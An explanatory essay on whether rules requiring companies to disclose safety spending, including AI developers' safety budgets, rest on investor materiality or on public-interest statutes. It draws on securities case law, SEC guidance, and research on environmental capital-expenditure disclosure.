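# Investor Materiality and Public-Interest Purposes as Legal Bases for Disclosing Safety Spending

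## What does it mean for a spending disclosure rule to serve investors or the public?

Governments require companies to disclose some of what they spend on safety, legal compliance and other public concerns. Such a rule can serve investors or the public. If a chemical company listed on a US stock exchange spends $40 million refitting a plant to reduce leaks, securities law may require it to report the sum because a cost that large could affect the value of its shares. A safety agency may order the same disclosure because several thousand people live downwind. If the company grows so large that $40 million no longer matters to its shareholders, the duty under securities law may lapse. The agency's order would still apply because the company's growth does not reduce the danger to people downwind.

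A spending disclosure mandate is a legal duty to report, to the public or to an authority, how much a company spends on a named purpose. Its legal basis is the statutory provision that lets some body demand the figure, together with the purpose for which the legislature granted that power. Courts can strike down a rule that goes beyond its legal basis, so the choice of basis limits what the rule can require. This matters for artificial intelligence because most of the people a serious failure could hurt are neither investors in the developer nor its customers.

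### What the legal basis settles

A disclosure rule's legal basis determines which companies must report. US securities law imposes disclosure duties on companies that raise money from the public. A company that keeps its securities off the public market owes no such disclosures, as the law professor Ann Lipton observed in *Mixed Company* (2018), even if the information matters just as much to society. A safety statute can instead base the duty on the hazard a company creates. In 1986, after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required US manufacturers to report each factory's toxic releases. The law initially exempted firms that used less than 10,000 pounds, or produced less than 25,000 pounds, of the listed chemicals in a year (Fung, Graham and Weil, *Full Disclosure*, 2007).

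A rule's purpose also determines which figures a regulator may ask for. Securities law bases disclosure on investor materiality, meaning whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important in deciding to buy, sell or vote. Paul Atkins, chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which writes and enforces these rules, reads the test narrowly. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), he argued that information must at least help someone evaluate financial returns. Other statutes support disclosure for purposes beyond informing investors. Congress, for example, has required banks to report their mortgage loans by the race, gender and income of the borrower.

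Investor and safety disclosure rules can also differ in who sees the spending figure. Anyone can read an SEC filing, though the SEC designs it for investors. An agency with a safety purpose has more choices. It can post the figure on a website, require it on a product label, provide it in a document on request, or keep it in its own files for its inspectors.

Enforcement also depends on the rule's legal basis. The SEC can punish a false filing, and investors can sue, but Lipton notes that investors recover damages only for monetary losses they can prove the lie caused. A company that overstated its safety spending without moving its share price would probably owe them nothing, and a neighbour who never bought a share has no such claim. Agency regimes rely on statutory penalties. Fung and colleagues put the nominal penalty at $25,000 for each violation of the toxic-release reporting requirements.

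### Three families of rule

There are three kinds of spending disclosure mandates. Securities law, with SEC rules as the main example, serves people who buy, hold or sell investments. Under the European Union's double materiality rule, a company must report a matter if it is material either financially or because of the company's effects on people and the environment. Agency regimes rest on statutes about safety or public accountability, and each has its own regulator and list of required disclosures.

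Investor and public-interest disclosure rules both use what Fung and colleagues call targeted transparency, in which a government compels organisations to publish standardised, comparable facts about specific products or practices to further a defined public purpose. Their examples include nutrition labels, school report cards and corporate financial reporting, which they count as the oldest large example in the United States. Their appendix, *Eighteen Major Cases*, lists financial reporting under reducing risks to the public, where the public means investors. The difference between serving investors and serving the public therefore lies less in the technique than in whose risk the statute names.

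That choice changes how disclosure is supposed to work. Fung and colleagues describe an "action cycle" in which people notice new information and choose differently, and companies notice the changed choices and improve. Something like this happened after Congress ordered ratings of how easily each car model rolls over. In 2001, thirty sport utility vehicle models earned only one or two stars out of five, and one earned four. By 2005, one model had two stars and twenty-four had four. Publicity about fatal accidents also pushed carmakers to improve, so the ratings were not the only cause. Investors can do their part in the cycle by selling their shares.

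Third parties can't respond to a disclosure by selling an investment or withholding a purchase. Problems such as pollution require a collective response, and Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) warn in *Targeting Transparency* that the groups who organise it may have agendas of their own. They also cite evidence that some chemical companies cut their toxic releases before the public or the press had reacted. A figure published for third parties can therefore work without a market, but only if it reaches a reader with some power to act, such as a regulator, legislature or newspaper, or if the company fears such a reader.

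### Five tests of an informative figure

Many published numbers are useful to no one. A spending figure is informative if it passes five tests, adapted from the design features that Fung and colleagues found across disclosure policies.

1. The rule defines the category. The toxic-release law names its chemicals and its unit, the pound. Safety spending, meaning money, staff or computing power used to prevent or reduce harm, has no such natural edge: an engineer who tests a product for dangerous faults may also be making it sell better.
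2. The duty covers firms whatever the item's relative size. Safety spending of $50 million is a tenth of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and a twentieth of one percent for a company that takes in $100 billion, and the public needs both figures.
3. Readers can compare the figure across firms and years, with a denominator. Some chemical companies changed their estimating methods and reported sudden drops in pollution that did not necessarily reflect real ones. And $20 million looks different beside a research budget of $100 million than beside one of $10 billion.
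4. Somebody other than the company verifies it. The US Department of Labor long checked only a small percentage of the financial reports that unions must file, and many arrived late or incomplete.
5. The people who bear the risk can get the figure and understand it. Officials in Washington, D.C., knew for years about lead in the tap water while the city's reports assured customers that it was safe.

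The test of definition is probably the hardest for safety spending to meet. Weil and colleagues say that mandatory transparency may not be feasible where no agreed metric exists, and that governments must then use other tools. They add that companies sometimes raise the measure they must publish without changing the outcome behind it. Spending is open to this problem because it is an input. A firm can double its reported safety budget by moving people from one department's accounts to another's, and a firm that finds a cheaper way to prevent accidents will look worse. An informative spending figure is therefore evidence of effort, and only indirectly of safety.

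### Lipton's case for a public record

Most disclosure regimes yield isolated facts about a single subject. Lipton argued in *Not Everything is About Investors* (2019) that only the federal securities laws require US companies to publish a broad account of their operations. Congress meant that account for investors, but because it is public, regulators, competitors, employees and local communities have long relied on it too. The annual report has become, more or less by accident, the nearest thing the country has to a general public record of what companies do.

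Lipton worries that this accidental source of public information is disappearing. Congress and the SEC have made it easier to raise large sums privately without triggering the duty to report, so a business can now grow enormous while the public learns little about it. The number of exchange-listed companies has fallen 40 percent, from roughly 7,800 in 1997 to about 4,700 today, according to Atkins's count in A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

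The count alone doesn't prove the point, because a company also leaves the list when a listed rival buys it, and the buyer's filings then cover its business. But mergers can also reduce the detail disclosed. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009), a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, reports that mergers absorbed 22 percent of the Fortune 500 between 1962 and 1969, and that combined accounts hid the profits of particular product lines until the SEC ordered companies to report them.

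Even when companies do still report, someone who wants a fact for social reasons has to ask for it in terms of financial return, and Lipton thinks this spoils the answer. *Mixed Company* gives the example of a trust that pays for the health care of retired car workers. The trust asked drug companies, including Vertex and Gilead, to explain to shareholders the very high prices of their specialty medicines. Its stated reason was that such prices might anger the public, provoke legislation and so hurt the companies. Lipton finds it far more plausible that the trust wanted to pay less for its members' drugs.

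The trust had reason not to state a social aim openly. Under some readings of US pension law, fund managers may not put any such aim ahead of returns, and managers who admit to one give the company an argument against them. But a company that answers the trust's question as worded will describe its own exposure to a backlash, and need not say whether patients can afford the medicine. Similarly, an investor's question about safety spending would be about whether the cost will hurt earnings, while the company's neighbours want to know whether it spends enough.

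It is harder to say how much distortion this causes in practice. The drug-price case rests on an inference about motive, and Lipton (2022), in *Corporate Reporting*, says only that the reframing "potentially" distorts what companies disclose. The private-company gap doesn't depend on such an inference, because a duty that begins with a public offering doesn't cover companies that don't make one.

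Lipton proposes a separate disclosure duty for all large companies, listed or not, with size measured by assets, employees and revenue. They would report on their finances, governance, environmental effects, treatment of workers, political activity and protection of customers, including safety. Her model is the European Union's system as it stood in 2022. American reformers also proposed general corporate disclosure for the public in the Progressive Era and again in the 1970s, but each time the result was disclosure for investors, who were expected to stand in for everyone else. Lipton thinks this compromise no longer works, because investors use their better information to push managers towards profit at the expense of workers and consumers.

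Some who want disclosure to serve the public do not think securities law has failed the public. *Disclosure's Purpose* (Sale, 2019) describes the basic aim of securities disclosure as levelling the field for investors, issuers and the public together. If that is right, companies could also use their existing securities filings to inform the public about safety spending.

The main reply to both of them is that one document cannot serve every audience well. Atkins makes this argument by quoting the Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who warned in 1976 against burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Each item that a company adds for some other reader costs money to prepare and makes the important items harder to find. Atkins is open to a general rule that would let companies leave out anything immaterial, even where the regulations specifically require it. *The Essential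 Role of Securities Regulation* (Goshen and Parchomovsky, 2006) narrows the audience further. It argues that the rules exist to create a competitive market for professional investors and analysts, a group that would not usually include a nurse who lives beside a chemical plant.

Narrower disclosure rules can also deprive shareholders of information they want. According to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), the SEC proposed in November 2026 to raise the threshold for reporting an executive's perks from $10,000 to $150,000. It also proposed to reduce the number of executives whose pay a company details, typically from five or more to two. A company could then leave an executive's $100,000 a year in perks unreported. Some shareholders would presumably want to know about those perks, whether or not they affect returns.

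Still, the reply seems right that investors' filings should not be loaded with public questions, though this counts less against Lipton than it first appears. It gives no reason why the public should not have a separate document. In *Mixed Company*, Lipton quotes another legal scholar, Michael Guttentag, who concluded that wider social aims should be treated as the basis for an alternative disclosure scheme. Lipton and Atkins could almost agree that a figure only third parties need does not belong in an SEC filing. They would disagree about whether anyone should create a separate scheme for disclosing it.

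Investor disclosure has held up unusually well, which is awkward for Lipton's side. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* argues that most disclosure regimes struggle to last because a few companies bear the costs and fight them, while the benefits are spread thinly over people who hardly notice. Financial reporting avoided this partly because pension funds and other large investors kept pressing for better numbers after each scandal. Union finance reports, which are spending disclosures that an agency collects, had improved little since Congress created them, as had reporting on workplace hazards. A public-interest mandate can name the right beneficiaries and still weaken if none of them are organised enough to defend it once the crisis that produced it has passed.

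## When does a safety-spending figure count as material to investors?

A US public company decides, with its lawyers and auditors, whether its safety spending is material to investors. Regulators and courts review that decision later, if at all. The legal test has no numerical threshold, so two firms with the same safety budget can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. A company that concludes the figure is material can still lawfully keep it private, because materiality alone doesn't require disclosure.

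### The test and the 5 percent rule

The test for materiality comes from a shareholder lawsuit over an acquisition. National Industries had bought 34 percent of a smaller company, TSC, and its nominees held five of the ten seats on TSC's board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve the sale of all TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the companies' statement to shareholders left out several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. A federal appeals court sided with Northway, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

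In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), Justice Marshall rejected a test based on what a shareholder "might" consider important. Almost any fact might be important, so managers who feared lawsuits over minor omissions would disclose trivial facts too, causing the "avalanche" that Atkins now warns of. The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, even if it would not have changed the vote. Marshall also described the test as a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the missing fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of information available.

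The total mix mattered in the case itself because TSC's shareholders already knew about the 34 percent stake and the five directors. One more sign of National's influence was therefore not so obviously important that a judge could call it material without a trial. By the same reasoning, a safety figure would add less if the company already reports its total research budget, describes its safety testing and lists its main risks. But the total budget doesn't show how much goes to safety, and an investor who suspects neglect would learn most from that figure. Such arguments are hard to settle in advance, and the Court left most of them to whoever weighs the facts at trial, often a jury.

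Twelve years later, in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied the same test to people buying and selling shares. Basic was holding preliminary merger talks. Meanwhile, it told the public that it knew of nothing to explain the heavy trading in its shares, according to SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee's *Speech by Commissioner Lee on Myths and Misconceptions about “Materiality”* (2021). For an uncertain event like a merger, the Court weighed its probability against its magnitude for the company.

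The weighing applies to the accident that the money should prevent, since the spending itself is not uncertain. Suppose a developer faces a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost it $20 billion, an expected loss of $200 million a year. Cutting safety staff saves it $50 million but raises the chance to 3 percent and the expected loss to $600 million a year. A reasonable investor would probably want to know about that cut. The Court did not require this calculation, and few companies could defend such precise odds, but a small budget can still be material because of the risk it controls. Only the company's own loss counts towards the magnitude, though. If the accident also cost outsiders $100 billion that the company would never have to pay, the expected loss in this calculation would be the same.

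Companies and their auditors wanted something easier to apply, and many treated a matter as immaterial if it changed earnings by less than 5 percent or amounted to less than 5 percent of assets. In *Too Big to Disclose*, the law professor George Georgiev (2017) records an even rougher rule, under which a matter is material if the board of directors would need more than five minutes to discuss it.

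The agency's accounting staff took on the 5 percent rule in the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). Their example was a company whose errors had overstated its net income by 4 percent. May it leave them uncorrected because they fall below the line? The staff answered no. A percentage is acceptable as a first step, but the company must then look at the circumstances, and the staff gave nine that could make a small error material:

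- the item allows precise measurement, so the error is not just a rough estimate
- the error masks a change in earnings or another trend
- it hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations
- it turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse
- it concerns a part of the business that the company has identified as important to its operations or profits
- it affects compliance with regulations
- it affects compliance with loan terms or other contracts
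- it raises managers' pay
- it conceals an unlawful transaction.

The list is a staff view, not a Commission rule. It also concerns misstatements in the accounts, which limits its use for safety spending. A company that correctly reports $10 billion of research costs, without mentioning that $300 million of that was spent on safety, has not misstated anything. Lawyers who consult the bulletin to decide whether to publish a breakdown are applying guidance written for a related but different problem. They have little other guidance, because the SEC and the courts have avoided bright-line tests elsewhere too.

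Companies also do not reliably concede that something is material when it exceeds 5 percent. Lee cites research by Andrew Acito, Jeffrey Burks and Bruce Johnson (2019) on companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. Managers frequently called an error immaterial while admitting that it exceeded 5 percent, often by a wide margin.

### When a company may say nothing

Public companies don't have to disclose a fact just because it is material. Many people believe they do, which Lee calls the most common myth in the field. A duty to disclose must come either from a rule that covers the subject or from something the company has already said that would mislead without the missing fact. Materiality usually limits what such a rule requires. For example, Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of requirements for the narrative parts of a filing, makes managers discuss only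 the trends and expenses that materially affect results, not every expense. Without Item 303, they might not have to discuss even a material expense.

Georgiev agrees that no general duty to disclose exists, but thinks the many specific rules, together with court decisions and stock exchange requirements, come close to creating one for past events. That is probably true of an expense large enough to move profits, because Item 303 is so broad. It is much less true of spending that investors care about for other reasons. Lee gives the example of political spending, which companies rarely disclose because no rule names it, even though the SEC received over a million requests to make them do so. Safety spending is in the same position, except for a few categories that particular rules name.

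Under a principles-based rule like Item 303, the company judges which facts are important enough to report. A line-item requirement instead specifies the facts to report. Some line items have no minimum, such as the duty to report all share buybacks, while others apply only above a fixed sum. When Georgiev wrote, a company had to report any transaction of more than $120,000 in which one of its directors had a material interest, regardless of how much the company was worth.

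Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, defends the principles-based approach in *The Materiality Standard for Public Company Disclosure*. It argues that materiality keeps irrelevant facts out of filings and adapts to new issues without new rules. It says that when Congress made companies report on mine safety and conflict minerals regardless of materiality, the requirements imposed large costs and distracted investors. It adds that these requirements don't cover companies that have never raised money from the public. Lipton proposes a wider law because of the same gap.

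When companies judge materiality themselves, the people making the judgement have reasons to favour silence. Lawyers and auditors want to keep their clients, and Lee argues that this inclines them to support what managers have already decided. In 2008 Bank of America asked its shareholders to approve the purchase of Merrill Lynch without telling them about billions of dollars in estimated losses there. Its lawyers had deliberated at length and concluded that the losses were immaterial. The bank eventually paid nearly $2.5 billion in damages and penalties. That omission came to light because the losses were too large to hide. If a company wrongly failed to disclose that it had halved its safety budget, the SEC and the public might not find out. Line items avoid this problem and make companies comparable, but it is disputed whether the SEC may write them for the benefit of people other than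 investors.

The consequences of failing to disclose depend on who sues and under what provision. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3 percent sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5 percent sulphur limit for ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was shrinking, and its share price fell 41 percent. An investor, Moab Partners, sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, arguing that Item 303 had required Macquarie to warn of the risk to its business.

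In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue, even if Item 303 requires the omitted information. The investor must identify a statement that the omission turned into a half-truth, which is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a critical qualification. In an illustration from Justice Sonia Sotomayor, quoted by SCOTUSblog, a child who has eaten a whole cake commits a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing, but tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

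Companies can still be liable for silence. The SEC can enforce Item 303 itself, and investors can sue under Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, a stricter provision that applies to registration statements, the documents companies file before selling shares to the public (usually Form S-1 for a first sale). It would cover a prospectus such as Anthropic's. Section 11(a) creates liability for pure silence about a material fact only if some rule requires the company to disclose that fact.

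A company whose annual report says that safety is its highest priority but gives no spending figure has probably broken no rule. Courts tend to dismiss vague optimism as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on. Actual investors may disagree, since Georgiev cites an experiment in which between 33 and 84 percent of them found such statements material. More specific praise is riskier. If the company writes that it "continues to invest heavily in safety" in the year it halved the budget, the cut looks like a critical qualification that it left out. If it writes that spending rose when spending fell, the statement is false.

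Lee saw a similar problem in the pledges companies made about political donations after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A pledge might create a duty to disclose the actual donations, especially if they contradicted it. How far this reasoning goes is unsettled. Law360 (2024) reported that the justices in the Macquarie case declined to say what counts as a half-truth and left the question to lower courts. A company that has to correct itself can usually do so without giving an amount, either by saying that spending fell or by deleting the boast. Fraud liability therefore makes companies more careful about praising their safety work, but it will seldom force them to disclose how much they spend on it.

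### Why the threshold rises with size

A test that compares each fact with the whole company gets harder to meet as the company grows. Georgiev uses the term "materiality blindspots" for matters that are large in absolute terms but that a very large firm may lawfully omit, because they are too small relative to the firm to alter the total mix of information. He examined three of the largest US companies, assuming each had applied the law correctly.

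Microsoft bought 80 companies between September 2006 and August 2016. For the 76 that were private, only Microsoft owed investors any disclosure. It did not file the purchase agreement or a summary of its terms for any of the 76, as it would have had to do for a material agreement. The largest of these deals was Skype, for $8.5 billion in 2011. Microsoft's SEC filings omitted the price of 72 of the deals, and for 53 of those no outside source gave it either. Two of the undisclosed agreements led to write-offs of $13 billion.

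Skype is a striking case but an awkward one for the argument. The price was 7.8 percent of Microsoft's total assets, above the 5 percent rule of thumb, so size alone can't explain why the company treated the agreement as immaterial. The vagueness of the materiality test must have helped. A separate line item required companies to report the purchase of a "significant amount of assets", but the threshold was 10 percent. Microsoft had also announced the price publicly, so investors lacked the contract rather than the price.

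Berkshire Hathaway is better evidence because its filings can be compared with those of a subsidiary. Berkshire had $552 billion of assets in 2015 and disclosed no individual legal proceedings in five years of annual reports, although it owned insurers, utilities and a railway. The railway, BNSF, still filed its own reports because investors held bonds it had issued before Berkshire bought it. Those reports described a price-fixing lawsuit, injury and asbestos claims estimated at $330 million to $445 million, and environmental claims estimated at $285 million to $500 million. All of this was material to BNSF, which brought in a tenth of Berkshire's revenue, but none of it appeared in Berkshire's filings. The claims are closely related to safety spending because they are partly the cost of injuring workers and polluting land.

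Georgiev adds that a rule on lawsuits lets companies omit damages claims worth less than 10 percent of their assets, a threshold he puts at $55.2 billion for Berkshire. That figure may be too high, because he used total assets and the rule refers to current assets, normally those a company expects to turn into cash within a year. The correct threshold would still be billions of dollars.

In 2015 Google reported $9.9 billion of capital spending and $12.3 billion of research and development, equal to 13.2 and 16.3 percent of its revenue. Research spending had risen 72.1 percent in two years, which Google attributed mainly to labour and facilities. The company was known to be working on driverless cars, delivery drones and ways of extending life, but it did not report what any of these projects cost, so investors could not tell which projects accounted for the increase.

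Georgiev thinks such gaps harm investors and competition. The 100 largest companies made up about 51 percent of the US stock market's value in late 2016, so anyone who invests in the whole market has a large stake in what they leave out. Smaller rivals must reveal projects and contracts that the largest companies can keep secret, which he calls a regulatory subsidy for bigness. He also points to signs that investors value the missing detail. Google's shares rose 7 percent immediately after it announced in August 2015 that it would report its businesses more separately. This is weak evidence, because it is only one announcement and Google was also reorganising the whole company, but it suggests that investors had wanted more detail than the law required.

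He proposes keeping the materiality test and adding fixed dollar thresholds to cover what it misses. For example, a company of any size might have to file any purchase agreement worth more than $1 billion. A percentage threshold would not work because it would grow with the firm. He notes that Congress used a fixed sum in 1933, when it required disclosure of certain contracts with utilities worth more than $2,500 a year, or about $46,500 in 2016 dollars.

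An obvious objection is that new disclosure duties could take money from better uses, reveal secrets to competitors or drive companies off the public markets. Georgiev replies that very large firms can afford the expense and already have the information, because they need it to run the business. He cites research showing that large companies that had left the stock market became more likely to keep filing with the SEC after Congress added to the requirements in 2002. His reply works well for a contract, which a company already has and can simply file, but less well for safety spending, because no company can look up that figure until someone has defined what counts.

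Georgiev has a stronger argument than those who object that investors already have too much to read. When a senator asked the SEC's chair in 2016 for evidence that investors were overloaded, the chair offered an eight-year-old telephone survey and research on consumers. That same year, the SEC's own committee of investors reported that most market participants did not feel inundated with useless information. Large funds have analysts and software to read filings, and the share price comes to reflect what they learn as they trade. Georgiev also argues that investors can't rely on simply asking for the information they want, because they have little bargaining power over the largest companies, whose shares a diversified fund can hardly avoid owning.

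Dollar thresholds have a different drawback for safety spending, where a small figure is often more worrying than a large one, unlike in an acquisition or a lawsuit. If companies had to report any safety programme that cost more than $100 million, a firm that spent $5 million would report nothing, and readers could not distinguish it from one that spent $99 million. To avoid this, the threshold would have to depend on the size of the firm or the danger of its work, and every firm above it would have to publish its safety spending, even if it spent nothing.

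### The same $300 million at two companies

Suppose an AI developer and a conglomerate with an AI division each spend $300 million a year on safety. The developer earns $6 billion before tax, so the spending equals 5 percent of its pre-tax income. The conglomerate earns $120 billion before tax, so the same spending equals 0.25 percent. The conglomerate would have to spend $6 billion on safety to reach 5 percent.

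At 5 percent, the developer can no longer use the rule of thumb to presume that the figure is immaterial. But the percentage also depends on the developer's profit that year. If profit fell to $1 billion, the same spending would be 30 percent of income. If the developer made a loss, as a fast-growing company may do for years, the percentage would be meaningless, and its lawyers would need another benchmark, such as revenue or total costs.

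At 0.25 percent, the conglomerate's figure can be material only for a reason other than size. The most promising of the SEC staff's factors is the importance of the business concerned. The staff wrote that an error in a small division is more likely to be material if managers have presented that division as important to future profits. This factor could apply if the AI division earns $3 billion, making safety spending 10 percent of its income, and the chief executive tells investors every quarter that AI is the company's future. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Litwin v. Blackstone* (2011), where the division was the investment firm's "flagship". Georgiev considers the exception very narrow and doubts that most conglomerates would meet it, because no single division matters enough to them. A conglomerate that has staked its reputation on AI seems more likely to meet it,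 because it resembles Blackstone more than Berkshire Hathaway.

A change in safety spending could also matter because of its effect on the earnings trend. Suppose the conglomerate spent $600 million on safety last year and earned $119.9 billion. This year it spends $300 million and earns $120 billion. Without the cut, it would have earned $119.7 billion, and its profit would have fallen instead of rising. If false accounting had produced that $300 million, it would have masked a change in earnings, and the staff's list would point towards materiality despite the tiny percentage. Here the saving is real and the accounts are correct, so the bulletin applies only by analogy. The analogy is still reasonable, because an investor who wants to know whether profits will keep growing would care that this year's growth came from spending less on safety.

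Other factors have little to do with the amount. A $300 million budget could be material if a law or contract required the company to spend $500 million, or if managers had earned bonuses by cutting it. The nine factors don't include the number of outsiders an accident might injure. The list isn't exhaustive, but an investor would still have to explain why those injuries mattered to an investment or a vote.

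Investors might not get the figure even if it is material. If a court accepted that 0.25 percent was material, the conglomerate would still have to disclose it only if a rule required it or to correct a half-truth. Item 303 would probably let the conglomerate explain a change in total research costs without separating out safety. The developer, at 5 percent, could try the same approach. Google attributed a much larger increase to labour and facilities. A regulator would need a line-item requirement that named and defined safety spending to get the $300 million figure from both companies.

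## What spending figures have investor-based rules produced?

Since the 1970s the SEC has required companies to report some of their spending on pollution control if the amount is material. This is probably the closest thing in US securities law to a safety-spending mandate with a long record, and it has produced some specific figures. American Electric Power, a large utility, estimated in its annual report that complying with limits on sulphur dioxide would take $1.2 billion of capital spending over two years, and reducing nitrogen oxides another $500 million, according to CFO's *The Greening of GAAP* (2004). Anyone could read those estimates for free, including people who lived near the power stations. But many companies gave no figure, and researchers found reasons to distrust many of the figures that were reported.

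### What the pollution rule requires

The rule began with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which required federal agencies to consider the environment in their regulatory work. According to the SEC's *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020), the agency responded in 1973 by requiring companies to disclose the material effects of environmental laws on their capital spending, earnings and competitive position. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued for more disclosure. In 1976 the SEC also required companies to disclose their material estimated capital spending on "environmental control facilities" for the rest of the current year, the next year and any later period they consider material. This requirement is now in Item 101 of Regulation S-K.

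This figure covers only capital spending, so it includes a filter on a chimney but not the wages of the people who run it. A company that redesigns a process to produce less waste has to decide for itself how much of the cost was for pollution control. The figure is also a forecast, and the rule does not separately require the company to report later what it actually spent.

In 2020 the SEC made its disclosure rule broader but less strict. Companies must now describe the material effects of complying with all kinds of government regulations, as many already did. An AI developer might therefore have to describe the effects of building secure facilities to satisfy a safety law, if those effects were material. But the only spending figure specified in the rule is still the one for environmental control facilities. That figure now covers the current fiscal year and any other material period,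 without specifically including the next fiscal year. The Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, had asked for a stricter rule that would give investors consistent, comparable data. The SEC declined because it wanted each company to tailor the disclosure to its own business.

Spending that no law requires is not among the named effects of compliance, however much good it does. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found this gap in the 2003 filings of 20 utilities with high carbon dioxide emissions. GAO's *Environmental Disclosure* (2004) reports that ten described plans to cut or limit their emissions voluntarily, but only one estimated the cost, at $21 million between 2004 and 2010. Much of AI developers' safety spending is also voluntary.

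### What a missing figure means

A company that reports no pollution-control spending may have none, may have judged the amount immaterial, or may be breaking the disclosure rule. GAO concluded that outsiders usually can't tell which without the company's records. It also reviewed 27 studies of environmental disclosure and set 12 aside as badly flawed or off the subject. Nine of the other 15 tried to judge whether companies disclosed enough, and most of the nine concluded that they did not. GAO could not confirm this conclusion because the researchers had counted items that the SEC did not require or had relied on their own reading of the rules. Patten and Freedman (2008), in *The GAO investigation of corporate environmental disclosure*, called GAO's investigation "an opportunity missed".

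GAO also cites research on 38 coal-fired utilities, which comes closer to a fair comparison because all of them faced the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. In their filings for that year, 22 estimated what compliance would cost and 16 did not. Those 16 probably faced costs too, but Congress had passed the law only late in the year, so some may not have known how much they would have to spend.

The best evidence on why companies report comes from Cho, Freedman and Patten (2012), in *Corporate disclosure of environmental capital expenditures*. They took Fortune 500 companies from industries that must report their toxic releases and compared each disclosed sum with numerical thresholds for materiality. The overwhelming majority fell below the thresholds, so most of the disclosures were probably voluntary. Cho and colleagues infer that companies that disclosed nothing probably had nothing material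 to report either. If so, most of those companies were obeying the law, and the law required very few figures even from large companies in polluting industries.

After allowing for size and industry, Cho and colleagues found that companies that volunteered spending figures had worse environmental records than those that did not, and that their records did not improve by comparison afterwards. The researchers conclude that companies published the figures to deal with political and regulatory pressure. The lack of later improvement is some evidence against the more innocent explanation that dirtier plants need more equipment. The pollution data may be unreliable because companies report their own toxic releases.

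Silva-Gao (2012), in *The Disclosure of Environmental Capital Expenditures*, found the opposite among US electric utilities. Companies with lower greenhouse gas emission rates were more likely to publish an amount, which she reads as a way of telling investors about a proactive environmental strategy. These companies also had higher capital spending overall, so they may simply have had more to report. The two studies covered different industries and pollutants, so they could both be right. In either case, companies that publish a figure differ from those that don't, so an average of the published figures would be a poor guide to an industry as a whole.

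Atkins expects that if the SEC requires only material information, as it now plans to, market forces will lead companies to disclose whatever else investors want. Pollution-control spending is a fair test of this, because companies have been free for decades to disclose immaterial amounts voluntarily. Some did, seemingly for reasons of their own, but no one could use the resulting figures to compare companies.

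### Forecasts that ran high

Because the rule calls for a forecast, researchers can check it against what the company later says it spent. Patten (2005), in *The accuracy of financial report projections of future environmental capital expenditures*, found that companies tended to spend less than they had projected. *The Psychological Influences Driving Management's Disclosure of Overstated Environmental Projections*, a 2019 conference paper, starts from the premise that managers often overstate these projections significantly. If a company forecasts $100 million a year and spends $60 million, anyone who relies on the forecasts will overestimate its spending by two-thirds.

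Companies may have inflated the forecasts to look responsible, but regulators also overestimate costs, and they don't have that motive. Morgan, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2014), in *Ex ante and ex post cost estimates of the Cluster Rule*, found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had overestimated the capital costs of a set of air and water limits for paper mills by 30 to 100 percent. Mills found cleaner technology and used the flexibility in the rules, and some closed or merged. A company's own engineers could easily have missed the same savings.

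Two findings in *Does managerial ability affect the quality of environmental financial disclosure?* (2019) complicate this defence. More able managers made smaller errors in projecting environmental spending, and managers in general forecast their total capital spending fairly accurately. If ordinary delays had caused the gap, total spending should have fallen short of forecasts as well. A continuing fall in the price of pollution control could still explain the gap, but the published research does not seem to settle how much of it comes from cheaper equipment and how much from exaggeration.

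The law gives companies little reason to forecast their spending carefully. GAO notes that SEC rules contain a "safe harbor", under which the agency generally does not treat forward-looking statements as fraudulent. A company risks a penalty for overstating last year's spending, but usually not for being too optimistic about next year's. Regulators could reduce the problem in a simple way, by making each company print last year's forecast beside the amount it spent.

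### What investors made of the figures

Some investors evidently cared about the spending. Clarkson, Li and Richardson (2004), in *The Market Valuation of Environmental Capital Expenditures by Pulp and Paper Companies*, studied firms that spent $8.7 billion on pollution control between 1989 and 2000. Investors treated this spending as a source of future benefits at low-polluting firms but not at heavy polluters. Silva-Gao, in *Do investors value environmental capital spending?*, also found that investors positively valued spending by utilities with lower carbon emissions.

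The usual explanation is that cleaner companies go beyond what the law requires and choose projects that pay for themselves, while dirtier ones spend only what they are forced to. Spending of $50 million can therefore be good news for investors at one company and merely a compliance cost at another. Investors could tell the difference only if they also knew how much each company polluted, and Item 101 does not require emissions data. Cho and colleagues had to take their emissions data from the toxic-release reports, which a public safety law requires.

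Studies of this kind relate a company's market value to its spending, but they don't show that publishing the spending figure moved the share price. Investors might have learned about a new treatment plant from a trade magazine instead. Investors' valuations are also a poor guide to public benefit. Shareholders valued a dollar spent at a dirty mill less than a dollar spent at a clean one, though the dollar spent at the dirty mill may well remove more pollution.

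### How much anyone checks

Independent auditors examine the totals for revenue, costs and capital spending that US public companies must file every year. A company's estimate of its pollution-control spending usually appears in the description of the business, which the auditor does not certify. Readers can therefore trust the total for capital spending far more than the part the company attributes to the environment.

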